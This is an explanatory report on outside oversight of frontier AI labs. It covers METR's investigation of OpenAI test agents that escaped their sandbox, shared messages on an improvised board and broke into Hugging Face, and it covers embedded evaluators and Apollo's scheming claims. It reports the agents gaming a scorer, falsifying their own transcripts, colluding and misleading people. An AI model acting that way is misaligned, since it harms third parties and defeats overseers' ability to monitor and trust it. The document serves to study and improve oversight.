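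METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and had read only the redacted public text, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

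Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR could share its broadest conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

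Anthropic's reason makes sense, because if it has found ways to make AI research faster, publishing them could help its competitors speed up too and add to the danger METR was investigating. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction. Readers would benefit most from seeing the evidence that is hard to interpret. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

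In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. The reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, is dated 4 December. In it, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions on the company's behalf but refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

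### When the company chooses the evidence

A reviewer can judge whether a company's conclusion follows from the evidence it provides, but not whether that evidence is representative. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 internal incident reports and finds nothing serious. If the reviewer picked them at random from a complete log, probably no more than about 14% of all the incidents were serious. At that rate, there is only about a 5% chance that 20 random reports would include no serious incident (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the company picked the reports, the reviewer can't use them to estimate how common serious incidents are.

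The pilot's checklist shows that such a review depends heavily on the reviewer's questions and the company's good faith. Anthropic corrected its answer about training because METR asked for more detail and Anthropic's staff investigated honestly. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. By autumn 2026, METR had much better access, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

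A reviewer who follows the structure of a company's report may also miss what the company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that Anthropic did not count cyber attacks among the main dangers in its August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

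In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning themselves and see which investigators were competent. Rival companies could also learn which safety measures work.

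In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It says it will instead give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions. Since autumn 2026, this has included letting METR staff work with access similar to that of employees.

Even a completely open company can only show its reviewers what it knows. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so it could not have told a reviewer about it.

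## Investigating incidents after they happen

An incident can reveal what a company did not know about its own models, and some of the records belong to the victim. But to explain the models' behaviour, a watchdog also needs the models, their transcripts and the staff who ran them, and it needs the company's permission to reach any of these. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much an outside investigator can learn when the company controls that access.

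### The break-in and who noticed it

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model that it did not intend to release. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and each other.

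According to OpenAI, agents found a way onto the internet on 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

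Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using monitoring software in which a language model separates real threats from routine alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

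OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the disclosure, apparently without suspecting its own agents. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had come across. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. This was twelve days after the agents behind the attack got onto the internet and a week after the attack ended.

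OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the package service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

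No watchdog could have seen these alerts. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but pre-release testing doesn't include monitoring the developer's internal network. Outsiders began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and agreed to give them access.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

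The investigators had to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, and how they reasoned. They also had to find out whether agents had hidden their actions, whether they had worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first provided part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the full message board. Most of the board arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators explained that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know what was missing.

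To measure the gap, on the second visit they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. For most of the messages about Hugging Face, they could not find the author. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages from the board to agents in the collection. With a sample of 100, the true share could still be as low as about 95%, and many transcripts had short gaps, so METR estimated that it had captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. METR's reviews of risk reports had been limited because it could not tell whether the company's evidence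 was representative, and this check largely solved that problem. The check depended on OpenAI's copy of the board being intact. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board before OpenAI made the copy, but METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages.

The extra visits changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators didn't discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report based on the original two days would have missed this.

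### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At an average of just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, each transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, searching every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, and then checked selected passages themselves. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

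GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. Using another developer's model would have removed this conflict of interest, though perhaps not the ordinary mistakes.

Safety filters were also an obstacle. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. METR ran into similar filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI gave it a version without them.

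METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model time in the six days, all supplied free by OpenAI. At that rate, 40 working days would use about $2.7 million, excluding salaries. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work through a token limit, which it raised from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. METR found that most were trying to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks so that they could cheat without failing, contrary to early reports that they were after the answers to their test.

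Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), agents on the board took less than four hours to find a way of working out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would help. OpenAI had never turned the check on, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

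The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. METR searched for agents that had tried to alert a person and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agent falsified records by appearing to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and in the reasoning it read, the agent always aimed to fool the automated scorer. METR found only a few attempts to mislead people, such as the harmful code with the innocent description.

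Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR's Frontier Risk Report had left open whether agents that cheat to finish a task would also pursue a goal beyond it. An agent that gives up its own score to help a group has gone at least a little further than cheating to finish its task. But the recruiting agents often picked agents with little computing budget left, and they told at least one that it had no score left to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. The investigators could not examine that training, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour it explained.

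### What METR could not determine

The day before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it published a proposal for what such an investigation should cover, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR proposed that investigators first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the cause, for example to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one, the kind it carried out at OpenAI, could supply basic facts sooner.

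| Access METR considers necessary or helpful | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with short gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
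| Retrain a model without some of its data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the model would do so again.

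The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that delay, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

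OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, though the message boards had started in May and agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not examine whether agents had attacked targets unrelated to the Hugging Face operation.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the removals noted in the text.

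METR also disclosed that, while drafting and negotiating the text, its staff knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell what it would have written without this pressure. Redaction rules do not address the pressure, and any investigator who relies on companies for invitations will face it too.

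### Other incidents and the problem of counting them

According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), by early September the public knew of three major cases in which AI agents had escaped a test environment and taken unauthorised actions. In one, during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some posed as its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before the case became public.

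Anthropic has also reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. METR has not given these incidents the same public attention. Its list of updates up to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no investigation of these incidents, and in early December METR's home page featured only the OpenAI investigation.

The best-known public collection of such cases is the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors review it before adding it. They group articles about the same event into one incident, so a widely covered case counts only once. The editors can check that an article describes a relevant event, but they have no access to company logs and rely largely on what journalists, victims or the company have made public.

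Such a database is useful for finding examples and recurring kinds of failure, but it cannot show how often AI causes harm. The number of incidents it records in a year is roughly

N = U × r × d

where U is the number of times people use AI systems, r is the share of uses that cause harm, and d is the chance that a harmful case becomes public and someone submits it. Suppose the count rises from 200 to 400. Use may have doubled while AI stayed equally safe, or journalists may have started covering cases they used to ignore. The count could even rise while r falls. To calculate r, researchers would need both U and d. Companies hold much of the data on use, and nobody can directly count the cases that never became public.

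The figures for agent incidents show how much d can matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents, compared with the three major public cases, by drawing on confidential company material as well as public sources. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI alone has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These counts use different definitions and cover different companies, so adding them or dividing one by another would be misleading. But a database built from news reports would have missed most of the cases in the two larger counts.

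### What aviation investigators can demand

Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they know roughly how many flights take place and the law requires operators to report accidents. In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and certain serious incidents. It must also preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take charge of them. The board's staff can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses.

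AI watchdogs have none of these powers. OpenAI did not have to notify METR, let it in, preserve the research model for it to test, or answer its requests for data. OpenAI chose to cooperate generously, and METR praised its openness. A company with more to hide could have refused, or let the investigators leave after two days with only the first 280 transcripts.

The NTSB also relies on companies. It routinely brings in the airline and the manufacturer because they know the aircraft best, much as METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain the data. But the board sets the scope of its investigation and decides which of the companies' proposed findings to adopt. It cannot order an airline to change anything, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

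Airliners also carry recorders built to survive a crash. An AI agent's transcript does a similar job, but at OpenAI some agents falsified theirs. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

METR published within six weeks of disclosure, while an NTSB investigation typically takes one to two years. METR was faster partly because it left out the training, the safeguards and the company's response, which an aviation investigator would normally regard as central to the cause.

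Legal powers do not guarantee cooperation either. California subpoenaed OpenAI about its incidents and is now suing the company. The state alleges that it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

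## Placing outside evaluators inside the companies

METR's investigators reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. An embedded evaluator would already have been working there and might have seen the warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May and June. Embedded evaluators are staff of an outside organisation who work inside an AI company for weeks or months. Ideally they have employee-like access, meaning the same systems, data and contact with colleagues as employees doing similar work.

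Apollo Research argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. An embedded evaluator can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and can see how staff use and monitor models the public never gets.

### Inspectors with a desk on site

Banks and nuclear plants have hosted outside inspectors for decades. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners at the largest national banks. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down, stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Its rules require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access as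 regular plant employees, and forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived.

Embedded AI evaluators have none of these powers. They work under a contract with the company and cannot compel it to produce a document, answer a question or stop a training run. They do usually negotiate the right to publish, whereas American law keeps bank examination reports confidential.

Inspectors who work on site and have legal powers can still fail to notice a problem in time. In 2012, more than 100 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase when its London traders lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they watch, so senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI's rules for its embedded evaluators also include cooling-off periods.

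### From a pledge to signed agreements

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. Gyges (2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

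The essay was mainly about pacing, or limiting how fast companies develop more capable AI. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying such limits, since a company could otherwise claim to have slowed down while continuing in private. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

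Evaluators quickly tried to settle what such a pledge should mean. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage, set five conditions:

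- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to what they find.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
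- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess their alignment. Accenture also helps other businesses use AI, so it may struggle to meet the forum's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled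 way to fund them.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it says commits companies to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is much looser than Amodei's, because a company can work with outsiders without giving them employee-like access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

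### What the evaluators can see

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff could use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also noted, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

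OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each organisation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of these agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

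| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | No number announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, according to the announcement | A handful of models with their unedited chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
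| Who sets the questions | Amodei's pledge covers safety commitments, incidents, models and training | Apollo drafted four claims to test; the two sides dispute the scope | Both agreed the topic; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
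| What gets published | METR's risk assessments | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |

Anthropic's terms tie METR's access to a job, while OpenAI's terms list or limit what each evaluator can see. This affects what evaluators can find by accident. METR, for example, came across the falsified transcripts only on its third visit to OpenAI. Evaluators who have to request each new kind of evidence need to suspect that it matters before they ask.

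The limit on what Transluce can publish also matters. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal-only. If Transluce found something similar, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

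METR's work at OpenAI is narrow in scope, but METR has more say over what to investigate. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities, test versions of the model saved during the run, and read monitoring records. It also recently looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to test it again.

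Goodfire will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. It plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this work is useful but looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Apollo's four claims

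Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to whether models ever try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue building frontier AI. Those claims became the basis of the OpenAI pilot.

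The first claim is that training did not give the model an incentive for subversion. To check this, Apollo Research needs training data, records of what earned a reward, and checkpoints that show when a behaviour appeared. METR had none of these when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The claim is worth checking because, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), earlier joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses.

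Apollo also has to check that models do not attempt subversion in strong tests, and that no model has attempted it during use by OpenAI's staff. The second claim is very demanding because a single attempt would make it false. Even if Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or 1,000 attempts in a million runs. Apollo would therefore have to rely on monitoring software that reads everything. The claim already looks false for the models in the Hugging Face attack.

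The remaining claim is that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any subversion. The evidence from tests and internal use depends on this claim, because if a model can plot without leaving signs that a monitor would recognise, clean tests and transcripts are only weak evidence that it isn't plotting.

Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Both will describe Apollo's methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

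### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that one stage of training rewarded models that hid their mistakes. Apollo could check the training records, but if it lacked access to the right ones, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

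The rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and a formal statement gives the public something to hold the company to. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that Apollo can learn only from staff, which may include some of the most damaging ones.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a concern about the company is unlikely to raise it under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

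The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers a few weeks earlier may have made staff even more cautious. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI, however, said the three had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know what the rules allow.

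### A dispute within three weeks

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both sides' statements.

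If Meinke is right, Apollo could test at most part of the claim about training, and only for one model, and could say nothing useful about internal use or detection. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more access later, and OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages. But OpenAI's announcement promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with access to only part of one model's training. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims.

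Before the dispute, Apollo had said that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted them partly because OpenAI agreed to let it explain its working conditions publicly, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Transluce negotiated a similar right. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and will describe its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

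### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

By their own accounts, the evaluators do not have the access that employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Searching staff messages can show an evaluator what worries employees before the evaluator knows whom to ask.

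In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that gives evaluators broader access, but they have not settled the details.

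OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and worries that OpenAI is backing away from it. He still welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and OpenAI started them voluntarily.

### Placing the arrangements on AVERI's scale

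The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues give a rough way to compare these arrangements. Level 1 is close to practice in early 2026, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Levels 2 and 3 move from time-limited checks on particular systems towards continuous verification that a company could not easily deceive. Level 4 would give "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough to support agreements between countries.

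Transluce's pilot still looks like Level 1, since it lasts six weeks, covers one set of tests and leaves OpenAI to decide on further access. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is further along because it is ongoing and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The levels fit both cases only loosely, because they describe audits and neither organisation is checking a company against an agreed standard.

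To reach the next level, evaluators would have to depend less on what a company chooses to tell them. They would need to draw their own samples from complete records, interview staff the company had not selected, and follow a problem from one model to another. METR did a small version of this in August when it randomly sampled messages from the agents' board. Evaluators at a higher level could run such checks routinely, and would also need assurance that nobody had altered the records.

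### Can a guest be a meaningful check?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, it is too closely tied to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The point about staff is hard to dismiss. Six people are very few for a frontier company, given that more than 100 examiners did not prevent the losses at JPMorgan.

If Anthropic revoked METR's access, it would face questions from investors, legislators and its own employees, because it has announced the arrangement publicly. METR would keep its income, since it takes no money from AI companies. However, a company can do much the same thing quietly by narrowing the scope of an evaluation or delaying a request. The public then finds out only if the evaluator complains, as Apollo did, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to.

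Companies also choose their evaluators, and could favour those who ask easier questions or study dangers the company already handles well. This is one reason to doubt whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, a question Aswad (2026) raises in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*. OpenAI can also screen the individual staff Transluce sends, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

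So far, companies do not seem to have chosen lenient evaluators. METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reports before Anthropic let it in, and Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI within weeks. Hosting several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator, but a company that wanted an easy assessment could still choose several lenient ones. Nuclear plant operators have no such choice because the regulator assigns the inspectors.

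Even a well-chosen evaluator with broad access may produce little that others can use. A Brookings article makes this point in its title, "In AI evaluation, access is not evidence". METR found this at OpenAI in August, when being on site did not make up for incomplete transcripts. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Confidentiality makes tests hard to repeat because other researchers usually cannot obtain the same model or data.

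Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. Readers can then see which claim an evaluator tested and what evidence it lacked. Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings hardly affect a company's decisions.

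### Keeping the companies' secrets

Evaluators who know about unreleased models and training methods become targets for spies and hackers. Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments, according to a Financial Times report relayed by EconoTimes. A nonprofit has far less money for security than the companies do, and a single leak could end its access to every company.

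Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this burden by supplying equipment and office space, so evaluators can leave confidential material on the company's systems. But evaluators lose some independence, because they may need permission to install their own tools, and the owner of a computer can usually see what its users search for. Transluce can use some of its own software and tests at OpenAI, but only on the models available to it. If evaluators kept the evidence on their own systems, they could continue their analysis after a dispute, but they would have to protect that evidence themselves.

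### Results so far

The arrangements are too new to have produced much. Transluce was not due to start at OpenAI until early December, and Apollo's two reports are still to come. The closest thing to a result is METR's November assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research. But METR began that work in August, and Anthropic announced the embedded access only two weeks before METR finished, so most of the assessment relied on the kind of negotiated cooperation METR already had.

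## Whether donors and staff ties compromise independence

Outsiders can rarely check what an evaluator saw inside a company, so they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. They have reason for caution if it has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or personal tie that could bias its assessment or make the public doubt it. AI watchdogs have four main kinds of tie to the industry. AI companies or their employees may give them money, their donors may own shares in these companies, their staff may have worked for one or hope to, and the watchdogs may depend on the companies for access and free use of models.

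Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has mapped these ties, argues that they undermine the field's claim to independence. Bak-Coleman examined the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found that, across much of the group, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move between all of them. The map is not exhaustive, and Bak-Coleman made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors. However, it links each connection to its source, which is sometimes an organisation's own website.

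### Money from companies and their staff

METR has not always refused donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. In 2025 it was still open to gifts from individual employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It admitted at the time that it was not immune from conflicting incentives.

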